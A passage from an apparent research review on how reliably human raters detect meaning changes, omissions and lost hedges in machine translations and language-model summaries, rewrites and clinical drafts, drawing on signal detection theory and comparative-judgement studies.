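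Having crowd workers discuss their disagreements has also failed to make their ratings consistent. In *IndicMT Eval* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers who were native speakers of five Indian languages first gave translations an overall score. These scores were highly subjective, a problem Clark and colleagues (2021) had also found. The researchers then tried error marking with MQM. In one version, three workers discussed their disagreements to try to settle on common standards, and in another, a fourth person combined three workers' marks. Neither produced consistent marks. The researchers then hired bilingual language experts with translation experience, whose scores correlated at 0.52 to 0.61 (Kendall's tau), depending on the language. The experts also practised on 50 sentences first, so their experience may not account for all of the improvement.

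### What the word "expert" combines

An expert rater usually differs from a crowd worker in several ways. A professional translator, for example, knows both languages well, but may also earn more, take longer, know the marking scheme, and have passed a stricter selection process. Each of these differences could reduce the number of missed changes, and some are much cheaper to provide than others.

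| Component | Closest test | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation skill | Freitag and colleagues: professionals and crowd workers on the same 0–6 scale | Selection and the number of ratings per segment also differed |
| Training in the scheme | Kocmi and colleagues: raters with MQM experience marked about as many errors as one ESA group and half as many as the other | The groups used different schemes |
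| Subject knowledge | Cantor and Marsh: people fell for fewer trick questions in their own field | Participants answered questions and did not rate texts |
| Pay | Speckmann and Unkelbach: a cash incentive hardly raised d′ | The participants were students answering trick questions |
| Time | Beucler and colleagues: people caught more errors on a second, unhurried look, but still missed most | The first look also came with a memory task |
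| Selection | WMT removed unreliable raters' scores in 2020, and its rankings still differed from the professionals' | There were no unscreened scores for comparison |

Translation skill has been tested most directly, because both groups rated the same texts on the same scale. The evidence on pay, time and subject knowledge comes mainly from trick questions, where people have nothing to check their answers against. Extra time might help more when raters have a source text. Popov and colleagues' translators had plenty of time and found many more errors than WMT's raters, but they were different people using a different scheme.

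When researchers have compared crowd workers with experts, they have often also changed whether raters could see the source and the document. An expert panel may therefore overturn a crowd's verdict because it saw more of the text, rather than because of its expertise.

### The case for non-experts

Crowd ratings were easier to defend when translation systems made more obvious mistakes. Läubli and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Callison-Burch, in which the combined ratings of bilingual crowd workers were very similar to those of experts. Those experts developed translation systems, however, and may not have been translators. Läubli and colleagues also cite Graham and colleagues (2017), who concluded from WMT 2012 translations that crowd workers could evaluate systems without experts, given proper quality control. These findings may no longer hold for fluent systems, whose errors are harder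 to spot.

Non-experts can still produce useful rankings. ESA, which doesn't require MQM training, produced rankings similar to MQM's, and Freitag's crowd workers did nearly as well in English to German. Hiring professionals at scale is also expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable MQM ranking takes about 950 segment ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English.

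Raters may also do better when the task is simpler. To check the errors they had planted in translations, Kim, Park and Kim showed native speakers of German, Chinese and Korean the source text with a clean translation and a damaged one. The speakers preferred the clean translation in 99.8% of cases and called the rest ties. Some errors were glaring, such as a sentence in the wrong language, but others were added or deleted negations and swapped names. The two versions were often identical apart from the planted error, which makes a changed word much easier to find than in a single translation.

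Professionals can also be careless or inconsistent. Läubli and colleagues had to replace one of their translators, who did poorly on documents with scrambled words. Freitag's six MQM raters for Chinese to English had similar workloads, but the strictest gave 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. Agreement among the professionals in the English–Korean study, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.25 in every condition.

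Researchers can reduce the effect of differences between raters by averaging several people's ratings, and crowd workers make this affordable. But averaging doesn't help if most of them accept the same fluent mistranslation.

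## Detecting errors in summaries, rewrites and drafts by language models

A translation follows its source closely, so raters can usually match each translated sentence to its original. Summaries, rewrites and drafted replies merge, reorder and omit material, so a rater may have to search a long conversation or medical file to check a single claim.

### Small errors and missing facts

Much of the detailed evidence comes from medicine, where clinicians now use language models to write up consultations, summarise patients' records and draft replies. Some of the errors are as small as those in the drilling report. One summary in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate". *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists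 a negative examination reported as positive and a former drinker described as a former smoker.

Models omit information more often than they invent it. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues of 100 clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found omissions in 25 and invented information in two. *For the record*, a 2026 review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues of AI systems that write clinical notes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Raters can find every invention by checking each sentence of a summary against the source, but to find omissions they have to start from the source and decide which facts the summary needed.

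In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, O'Kane's team describes a large evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences. Models had invented 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omitted 3.45% of those in the transcripts. O'Kane's team adds that 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions were serious, meaning that they could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. At these rates, a 40-sentence note of a 200-sentence conversation would contain about 0.6 invented sentences, 0.26 of them serious, and omit about 7 sentences, 1.15 of them serious. Serious omissions would therefore outnumber serious inventions by more than four to one, even though a single invention is more likely to be serious than a single omission.

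Many omissions, such as a missing symptom, don't make a summary false, so raters looking only for false statements would miss them. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, models most often left out patients' social circumstances, reported symptoms, and normal findings. A missing normal finding is easy to overlook, but without it, the next doctor can't tell whether someone checked and found nothing wrong or never checked.

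### Human performance on SummEdits

SummEdits (Laban et al., 2023) is a collection of 6,348 lightly edited summaries from ten fields, including Shakespeare scenes, American bills and sales calls. One edit changed "limited" to "abundant" in a sentence about a method that helps when training data is limited. Reading the source takes up most of a rater's time, so Laban and colleagues had the annotator who checked each original summary also judge all its edited versions. Only 58% of the original summaries were accurate and well written enough to use.

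At least 20% of the items in each field had more than one annotator. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, averaged 0.82 with borderline items included and 0.92 after the researchers removed them. The researchers used these shared items to estimate human balanced accuracy at 90.9%, compared with 82.4% for GPT-4, the best model they tested. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inconsistent summaries that the rater flags and the share of consistent summaries that the rater passes. Every summary had been edited, including those that were still consistent with the document.

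The 90.9% probably overstates how well people would do without help. The annotators had just approved the unedited summary, so they only had to judge the edit. Their labels also served as the answer key, so if they all missed the same inconsistency, their answers counted as correct. When Laban's team also gave GPT-4 the unedited summary, its score rose to 88.9%, which closed about three-quarters of the gap with humans. If people benefit as much from seeing the unedited summary, they would score about 84% without it, but the researchers didn't test this.

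Many of the edits were also fairly conspicuous. Among the inconsistent summaries, 78% had an altered name or phrase, 48% had a word replaced by its opposite, 22% had an invented fact and 18% had an added negation. These total 166%, so many summaries contained more than one kind of edit. The models' average score rose from 59.2% for summaries with one kind to 74.1% for those with four. People would presumably also find summaries with only one kind harder.

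In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) made a harder test by having models replace one short part of each summary. They also discarded changes to dates and numbers and swaps of words for their opposites, because they considered these edits trivial. Among models released up to early 2025, the best were correct about 73% of the time. Current models are several generations newer, so these scores are a poor guide to their abilities.

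The results do show that accuracy alone is not enough. Half of the summaries were inconsistent, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged about 73% of the full set correctly. GPT-4o caught 72.5% of the inconsistent summaries and Claude only 53.7%, but their overall accuracy implies that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 26% of the consistent ones and Claude about 6%. This gives a d′ of roughly 1.2 for GPT-4o and 1.6 for Claude, so Claude was better at distinguishing consistent from inconsistent summaries despite catching fewer errors. More than 20 models all approved the same 60 inconsistent summaries, some of which contained only a slight shift in meaning.

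### Rewrites that change the writer's argument

People who ask a model to improve their own writing should be well placed to notice a change of meaning, because they know what they meant. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* includes an experiment in which 100 people each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and 55 to a group that could use one however they liked. In the second group, 28 people used the model little or not at all for the writing itself, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

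A language model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without a model. The heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have held weaker opinions to begin with. Many of them had no earlier draft, so the figure measures a difference between groups rather than a change that a writer could have found by comparing two texts.

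Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without a model rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. Neither result shows whether heavy users noticed changes of meaning. A writer can sense that an essay sounds like someone else without noticing that it makes a different claim, and a satisfied writer might have overlooked the new claim, thought it unimportant or come to agree with it.

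The same researchers gave three models 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each. For both the models' revisions and the students' own, they measured how far the word frequencies differed from those in the original essay, with 0 meaning no difference. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7. With so many words changed, highlighting them would do little to direct a reader to the changes that matter.

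In one example, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed "perhaps" from the second. An attentive reader could notice a problem without seeing the original, because the new reason contradicts the conclusion that America was not ready. Removing "perhaps" creates no contradiction that would alert the reader.

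### Lost hedges

Models often drop or weaken words such as "perhaps". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the rewrite presented the disease as the cause. The table shows how often the rewrites expressed more or less certainty than the source.

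| Task | Rewrites with changed certainty, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 38–64% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44–75% |
| Paraphrase a radiology finding | 24–38% |
| Simplify a radiology finding for a patient | 13–27% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Repeated rewriting made this worse in radiology, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. When the researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same degree of certainty, about 40% of the scientific rewrites still changed the certainty, although increases and decreases were now roughly equal.

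The language model GPT-5.4 mini made these judgements, and they include slight differences, so the table doesn't show how often a rewrite would mislead someone. To check its judgements, Belem's team recruited crowd workers to compare 240 pairs of sources and rewrites, and kept the answers of 129 workers. The workers saw the two texts side by side, without being told which was the source, and rated on a five-point scale which text expressed more certainty.

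The workers agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25. The average worker's answers correlated at 0.34 (Kendall's tau) with the mean answer of the others, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5.4 mini. This task was easier than ordinary rating because the texts were short and the workers knew to look at certainty. A rater who also has to judge style and completeness would probably pay less attention to hedges.

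Averaging can make such judgements more consistent. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one person's rating, the reliability of the average of k ratings is

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

If agreement between raters has an alpha of 0.25, it takes 12 raters for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8. This assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so averaging doesn't help if most raters read "suggests" and "shows" as equally certain.

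The low alpha also doesn't prove that people overlook lost hedges. Many of the pairs may have differed very little, leaving raters little to agree on, and people disagree about how certain a word such as "likely" sounds.

### Professionals checking drafts

Clinicians have more reason than crowd workers to check carefully, since they are responsible for what they sign. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four.

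Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled a medication name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a fourth treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. These errors are more serious than most subtle changes of meaning, but they also differ in kind, because detecting most of them required medical knowledge rather than a comparison of two wordings.

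Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in place. An edit therefore doesn't prove that a physician checked the draft carefully. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro's team suggests that seeing many correct drafts may have made the physicians less watchful.

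The simulation had only 20 physicians and four errors, so the percentages are uncertain. A miss could also mean that a physician noticed the error but decided not to correct it. The physicians may have been less careful because they had no real patients. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, and if errors are rarer in ordinary work, clinicians will have less reason to expect them.

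In practice, clinicians ignore most drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In three early trials in working health systems, clinicians used between 12% and 20% of the drafts, and in one, they sent only 2.6% with few or no changes. In a separate simulation covered by the review, about 7% of AI drafts on cancer care posed a risk of severe harm or death. Low use limits the harm that bad drafts can do, but clinicians also reject drafts because of their tone or relevance, so a well-written, relevant draft with one wrong detail has a good chance of being kept.

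Human review looks much more reliable in research on dictated notes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* followed 217 notes through three stages. Software transcribed the physician's speech, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The last column of the table is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that were clinically significant.

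| Version | Error rate | Share clinically significant | Rate of clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4% | 5.7% | 0.42% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4% | 8.9% | 0.036% |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3% | 6.4% | 0.019% |

The transcriptionists removed about 95% of all errors and about 92% of the clinically significant ones. The physicians' review changed the overall error rate much less, though the figures are too rounded to show exactly how much. O'Kane and colleagues report that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These are probably percentages of notes with at least one such error, since only 5.7% of individual errors were clinically significant. If so, about one in 13 signed notes still contained a clinically significant error.

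Several differences could explain why the transcriptionists did so much better than the physicians in the simulation. Finding errors was their whole job, and errors were frequent enough that they could expect some in every note. They could normally listen to the recording and compare it with the text word by word. Speech recognition also tends to replace a word with one that sounds similar, which often, but not always, produces nonsense. O'Kane and colleagues mention a system that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes.

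Reviewers lack some of these advantages when a language model writes notes from a conversation, because the model selects and rewords what people said, leaving no word-by-word match to check. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, and conclude that errors with clinical consequences persist even under controlled conditions. The transcriptionists' success is good evidence that people can remove most errors when they have time, a clear task and a source that is easy to compare, but weaker evidence that a busy physician will notice a missing symptom in a fluent summary.

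### Confident and polished wording

When raters can't check every claim, they may judge accuracy partly by how confident a text sounds. Hosking and colleagues tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) by generating outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity and having people mark the errors. They found that assertiveness was a confounding factor because the errors people reported depended partly on how assertive the output was.

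Confident wording could make errors harder for raters to notice, which would lower their sensitivity (d′), or it could make raters less willing to report an error they half suspect, which would raise their criterion. Telling raters to flag anything doubtful would help only with the second problem.

A writer may have good reason to be confident, so confident wording is not always misleading. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the answers were correct. People's confidence generally matched the model's accuracy less well than the model's internal confidence did. When the researchers selected explanations whose style matched that internal confidence, the gap narrowed for all three models tested.

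People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory,

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the inverse of the z function, so a d′ of 1.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86. The gap in AUC between people and models narrowed in all three experiments. The evidence was very strong in two of them, with Bayes factors above 100, and moderate in the other, at 6.48. A Bayes factor of 100 means that the results are 100 times likelier if there was a real difference than if there was none.

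These results suggest that hedges are useful to readers when they reflect how reliable a claim is. A model that turns "may" into "will" therefore changes the claim and also removes a sign that could have helped the rater decide which claims to check.

Good organisation can have a similar effect. O'Kane and colleagues found that AI-written notes scored higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy, and that average quality scores did not consistently match clinical safety. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which lay readers' satisfaction with replies to patients did not always match clinicians' ratings of the information in them. A well-organised text could receive a high overall score despite containing a serious error.

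### Measuring people's hits and false alarms

No study appears to have varied the size of a meaning change in model outputs and measured both hits and false alarms for unaided human raters. SummEdits includes both consistent and inconsistent edits, but its annotators knew the original summary. Biro's simulation gives miss rates for four quite different errors, and Belem's crowd workers had no answer key. Researchers therefore can't say how miss rates vary with the size of the change, or how often raters flag texts that have no errors.

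A suitable experiment would start with accurate summaries and change their meaning by increasing amounts. For example, "may leak" could become "will probably leak" in one version and "will leak" in another. Other summaries would have only harmless rewording, so that raters couldn't treat every unusual phrase as an error. Each rater would see the source and one version of the summary, without knowing whether it had been altered.

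Such an experiment would not need to be very large. If raters catch 60% of the changes of a given size and wrongly flag 10% of the accurate summaries, researchers could estimate d′ to within about 0.3 with 95% confidence from 200 judgements of changed summaries and 200 of accurate ones, provided the judgements are independent. That would be enough to distinguish a d′ of 1.5 from one of 0.5. Measuring omissions would take more preparation, because researchers would first have to decide which facts each summary needed to include.

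## Judging two outputs side by side

A rater comparing two summaries only has to decide which one looks worse, whereas a rater checking a single summary has to decide how wrong it must look before reporting an error. Comparing should therefore be easier, and a long-standing theory in psychology predicts by how much.

### Thurstone's comparative judgement

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone described how people choose the better of two things, such as handwriting specimens. People don't always make the same choice when shown the same pair again, so he reasoned that the impression each specimen makes must vary from one occasion to the next. He defined his scale so that these impressions follow a normal curve. The judge chooses whichever specimen makes the better impression at the time.

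The same reasoning applies to a faithful text and a changed one. On average, the changed text looks more wrong by d′ standard deviations, where d′ is the rater's sensitivity. The difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of either impression. The chance that the rater correctly picks out the changed text is therefore

proportion correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

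where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. For a d′ of 1.5, this is Φ(1.06), or about 86%. The table compares this with judging one text at a time, when half the texts are changed and the rater doesn't lean towards either answer.

| d′ | Correct, one text at a time | Correct, choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 86% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 92% |

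The rater is equally sensitive in both columns, but has more evidence when a second text is present. Comparison can help further if something affects both impressions equally. In Thurstone's example, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens. An odd technical term that appears in both outputs would likewise make both look suspicious. If r is the correlation between the two impressions, the proportion correct becomes Φ(d′/√(2(1 − r))). With a d′ of 1.5 and an r of 0.5, the proportion correct rises to 93%.

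These figures assume that exactly one of the two texts contains a change of meaning. Researchers can ensure this by planting an error, but ordinary pairs may have a change in both texts or in neither. If each output has an independent 5% chance of containing a change, about 90% of pairs will have no change and only 9.5% will have a change in exactly one text. In most pairs, the rater's choice would then not depend on noticing a change.

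The formula also holds only if nothing else affects the choice. If the changed text is better written, and this offsets 1 of the 1.5 units by which it looks worse, the rater will reject it only 64% of the time. A habit of rejecting the text on the left, which *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls position bias, can also lower accuracy. If this bias is also worth 1 unit, the rater will be right 96% of the time when the changed text is on the left and 64% when it is on the right, or 80% on average.

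Position made little difference when Zouhar and colleagues showed professional translators up to four translations at once.

Perception researchers generally prefer a choice between two options because the results don't depend on how ready a person is to say "yes". But Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* that yes-or-no answers give more precise estimates of the faintest signal a person can detect for the same number of trials. This is partly because someone who notices nothing can still guess the right one of two options half the time.

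### A test with professional translators

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested whether comparison helps in practice. Professional translators judged news translations in three settings:

- They saw one translation at a time and marked its errors with MQM.
- They saw two translations side by side and marked the errors in both.
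- They saw two translations side by side and only said which was better, or that they were about the same.

Eight translators worked on Chinese to English and ten on English to German. Each translation had the same three raters in every setting, so differences between raters can't explain the results. For each language pair, the researchers chose five pairs of systems that an automatic metric scored as similar in quality, since small differences are the hardest to judge. They left out the segments rated by one Chinese–English translator who had marked far more errors than the others.

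| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Same marking of shared errors, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Same marking of shared errors, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
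| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |

Alpha measures how much the raters agreed on which translation, if either, was better. For English-to-German translation, it rose considerably when raters marked errors side by side, but hardly at all when they only picked a winner. Song and colleagues suggest that picking a winner consistently is harder because raters have to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. They may also stop at the first obvious difference, whereas marking errors requires them to go through both texts.

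The evidence for this distinction comes mainly from the 104 English–German segments, because both gains were small in Chinese to English. Comparison alone also brought a modest gain in a study of images, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026). Kappa was 0.37 when people compared two images directly and 0.31 when the researchers derived the comparisons from separate ratings.

The figures for shared errors cover wording that appears in both translations. A rater who marks "arabica" as an error in one should also mark it in the other. Raters who saw the Chinese–English translations separately marked the same words in both only 27% of the time. Raters who returned to the same translations after two months were similarly inconsistent.

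Seeing the translations together may account for only part of the improvement. Consistency also rose for translations that raters had not compared directly, from 27% to 47% in Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% in English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the raters' standards in general. Practice could also have helped, because the raters marked single translations in 2023 and pairs in 2024. For translations shown together, consistency rose by about another 21 percentage points in Chinese to English and 16 in English to German, roughly half of their total gain.

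### Consistency without more errors found

Raters can become more consistent without finding more errors, but in Chinese to English, Song's raters did mark more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations side by side. They had previously classed some of these as problems of terminology or style. But when the researchers reviewed 50 segments from the system with the largest increase, they found many accuracy errors that raters had not marked at all when seeing one translation at a time.

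English to German showed no similar increase in accuracy errors. The average number of errors of all kinds that each rater marked rose only from 900 to 946, and in Chinese to English it fell from 2,936 to 2,642. Comparing outputs may therefore have drawn raters' attention to meaning in one language pair without making them mark more errors overall.

Zouhar and colleagues' raters marked fewer errors when they saw several translations at once. Using a version of ESA, they marked 1.9 errors per segment with one translation on screen, 1.3 with two, 1.5 with three and 1.6 with four. For all ten sets of translations, they also gave average scores 5 to 11 points higher when they saw two translations at a time instead of one.

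The raters spent 78 seconds per segment with one translation on screen and 55 seconds with two. They may have missed errors because they spent less time on each translation, or seeing two translations together may have kept them from marking harmless wording. Without a list of the real errors, researchers can't tell which explanation is right. Raters did agree with each other slightly more when they saw three translations at once. Two people's scores for the same translation then differed by 17 points on average, compared with 20 when they saw one translation at a time.

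Language models show a similar trade-off in *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which scores their error marks against human ones. When Gemini 3 Flash judged two translations together, the share of its marks that matched human marks rose from 49.1% to 53.7%, but the share of human marks it found fell from 38.9% to 32.5%. It also became better at ranking translations. If people behave the same way, a side-by-side display would work well for choosing between two texts but poorly for finding every error in them.

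### Ties and long texts

Song's raters gave tied scores least often when they saw one translation at a time, but they didn't necessarily notice more real differences. A rater who catches an error in one translation and misses the same error in the other will give different scores to two equally good translations. Showing both translations together prevents some of these false differences.

Ties can also hide real differences. Two of the English–German systems produced very similar translations. When raters only picked a winner, they called 37% of these pairs a tie, and their choices showed no significant difference between the systems. When the same raters marked errors, one system did significantly better, whether they saw the translations separately or together. A tie may mean that the rater noticed no difference, or noticed several and thought they balanced out.

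The value of comparison also depended on length. The next table gives alpha for the shortest and longest thirds of the segments.

| | English–German, about 11 words | English–German, about 129 words | Chinese–English, about 13 words | Chinese–English, about 53 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, marking errors | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Side by side, marking errors | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
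| Side by side, choice only | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

For short segments, picking the better translation produced almost as much agreement as marking errors side by side, but for the longest English–German segments it produced less agreement than marking errors in one translation at a time. Each group contains only 34 to 74 segments, so the exact figures are uncertain. The pattern is plausible, though, because a rater can easily compare two short sentences word by word, while comparing two long paragraphs takes much more searching and remembering.

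### What comparison cannot reveal

If both outputs say that the unlined wells "will leak" when the source says "may leak", comparing them with each other doesn't help the rater notice the change. Song's consistency measure can't detect the oversight either, because it counts only errors that the rater marked in at least one translation. Preferring one output also doesn't show that it is accurate, since both could contain serious errors.

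Omissions are difficult for a different reason. Psychologists call a difference alignable when both items have different values for the same feature. *Exploring the Role of Alignability Effects in Promoting Uptake of Energy-Efficient Technologies* gives the example of two snacks with different calorie counts. If only one label mentions salt, the buyer has nothing to compare it with. The difference between "may" and "will" is alignable, but an exception that appears in only one output has no counterpart in the other.

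Comparison seems particularly good at bringing out alignable differences. *Structural Alignment and Linguistic Contrast Help Children Learn a Key Principle* describes an experiment by Gentner and Gunn in which people first looked for something two concepts had in common. They later listed more differences for those pairs than for new ones. This suggests that lining up two texts would help raters more with a changed word than with a missing clause, although the experiment did not use texts.

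A rater comparing two outputs may notice that only one includes "except wells sealed before 2010". But without the source, the rater can't tell whether one output omitted the exception or the other invented it. If both outputs omit it, the rater can only discover the omission by checking the source.

A small change is also harder to find when the outputs differ in many harmless ways. Suppose that one difference changes the meaning and m others do not, and that each makes an independent impression on the rater. The chance that the real change looks the most suspicious is

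∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^m dx

where φ is the height of the normal curve. With one harmless difference and a d′ of 1.5, this gives the same 86% as before. With nine, it falls to about 51%. This may help explain why native speakers almost always preferred the clean version in the earlier test with planted translation errors, where the error was often the only difference.

Comparison can also change which qualities raters consider. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people scored responses from 1 to 7, either individually or in pairs. The two sets of scores implied inconsistent rankings in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people focusing on different qualities when they see two responses together. If the most noticeable difference is tone or length, raters could pay less attention to a change to a word like "may" than they would in a single text.

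### Highlighting the differences

Software can reduce how much raters have to search by highlighting the words that differ. This should work best when two outputs are nearly identical, because a change from "may" to "will" might then be the only one highlighted. If a model wrote each output from scratch, the software could highlight most of the words, which would hardly narrow the search. A more selective tool would highlight only differences that seem to affect the meaning.

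Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023), in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, built a tool that highlights where a text and its translation differ in meaning. A model scores how closely the two match in meaning. The software then tries deleting corresponding phrases from both texts and highlights those whose removal raises the score most, favoring short phrases. It repeats this until no deletion makes the texts match noticeably better.

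In the first experiment, bilingual crowd workers looked for small differences in meaning between English sentences and their French or Spanish translations. In one altered sentence, "the title of executive producer" had become "a senior role". Workers who saw highlights found more of the differences, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.51 to 0.66 for French and from 0.33 to 0.52 for Spanish. Each group had only six people, and the researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1.

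The second experiment tested whether people noticed serious errors in English translations of Portuguese texts. Some translations contained invented or untranslated material, while others had one or two changed words that reversed the meaning, such as "harms" instead of "benefits". Without highlights, people often overlooked these reversals. They were more likely to notice the other errors, though some rated them as minor. Highlights significantly increased the share of reversals that people caught, but did not significantly change the share of their reports that were correct.

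Briakou and colleagues compared the highlights with words that people had marked in 418 English–French sentence pairs with some difference in meaning. On the English side, the highlights covered only 61% of the words people had marked, and 58% of the highlighted words were ones people had marked. Some participants complained of false positives or worried that relying on highlights would make them less alert to errors elsewhere.

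Highlights can also influence the judgements that researchers use to evaluate them, so *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) compared the passages its software highlighted with those that people had selected without seeing the highlights.

Briakou and colleagues highlighted differences between a source and its translation, so their results may not apply to comparisons of two outputs. Highlighting only the differences between outputs would not mark an error that appears in both, and a rater who trusts the highlights might be even less likely to check that error against the source.

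## Second readings, checklists and machine assistance

One way to catch more errors is to have someone read the text again with the marks from the first reading still in place. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested this in *MQM Re-Annotation* with professional translators and news translations from WMT 2023.

### Revising earlier marks

Three translators marked the errors in each document using MQM. One of them later revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised a language model's marks. The translators could delete a mark, change its position, category or severity, or add new marks. They did not know where the existing marks came from. The table gives each action as a percentage of the existing marks.

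| Source of the existing marks | Language pair | Deleted | Changed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater | Chinese–English | 10.9% | 7.8% | 30.1% |
| The same rater | English–German | 10.2% | 6.4% | 41.0% |
| Another rater | Chinese–English | 25.3% | 12.8% | 59.2% |
| Another rater | English–German | 20.9% | 11.7% | 54.6% |
| A language model | Chinese–English | 28.7% | 23.3% | 173.8% |
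| A language model | English–German | 24.9% | 27.6% | 202.1% |

Raters who revised their own marks added three to four times as many as they deleted. The text and the scheme were the same both times, so they had most likely overlooked these errors in the first reading. In Chinese to English, they kept 89 of every 100 original marks in some form and added 30, so about 75% of the final list came from the first reading. In English to German, the share was 69%. When a different person revised the marks, the shares were 56% for Chinese to English and 59% for English to German. If the final lists contain only real errors, these figures are upper limits on the share of errors that the first readings caught. The true shares were probably lower, because the lists leave out any error missed in both readings.

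The added marks could also be quibbles, made because raters felt a second reading ought to produce something. Riley's team therefore measured agreement between raters who had revised their own marks and raters who had revised each other's. Neither group had seen the other's marks, so copying can't explain any increase in agreement. In one comparison for English to German, the overlap between marks (an F1 score calculated by character) rose from 0.32 before revision to 0.39 after it. Agreement on which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal, rose from 57% to 66%. The gains for Chinese to English were smaller, with overlap rising from 0.31 to 0.36 and agreement on the translations from 53% to 57%. Longer lists of marks overlap more by chance, but quibbles alone would be unlikely to bring raters' rankings closer together.

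A second reading helps least with changes that are hard for everyone to notice, because the second reader will probably miss them too.

### Over-reliance on earlier marks

Raters may also trust existing marks too much. To measure this, Riley's team added false marks to one document in each language pair. They randomly chose one or two words that none of the three original raters had marked, and labelled them a major error in a random category. Raters left 13% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. The median rater kept fewer, 9% and 13.5%, because a few raters kept many, including one English–German rater who kept 79%.

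A few of the randomly chosen words may have contained real errors that three people had overlooked. Even then, a random category would rarely have matched the error, so a careful rater would have edited the mark.

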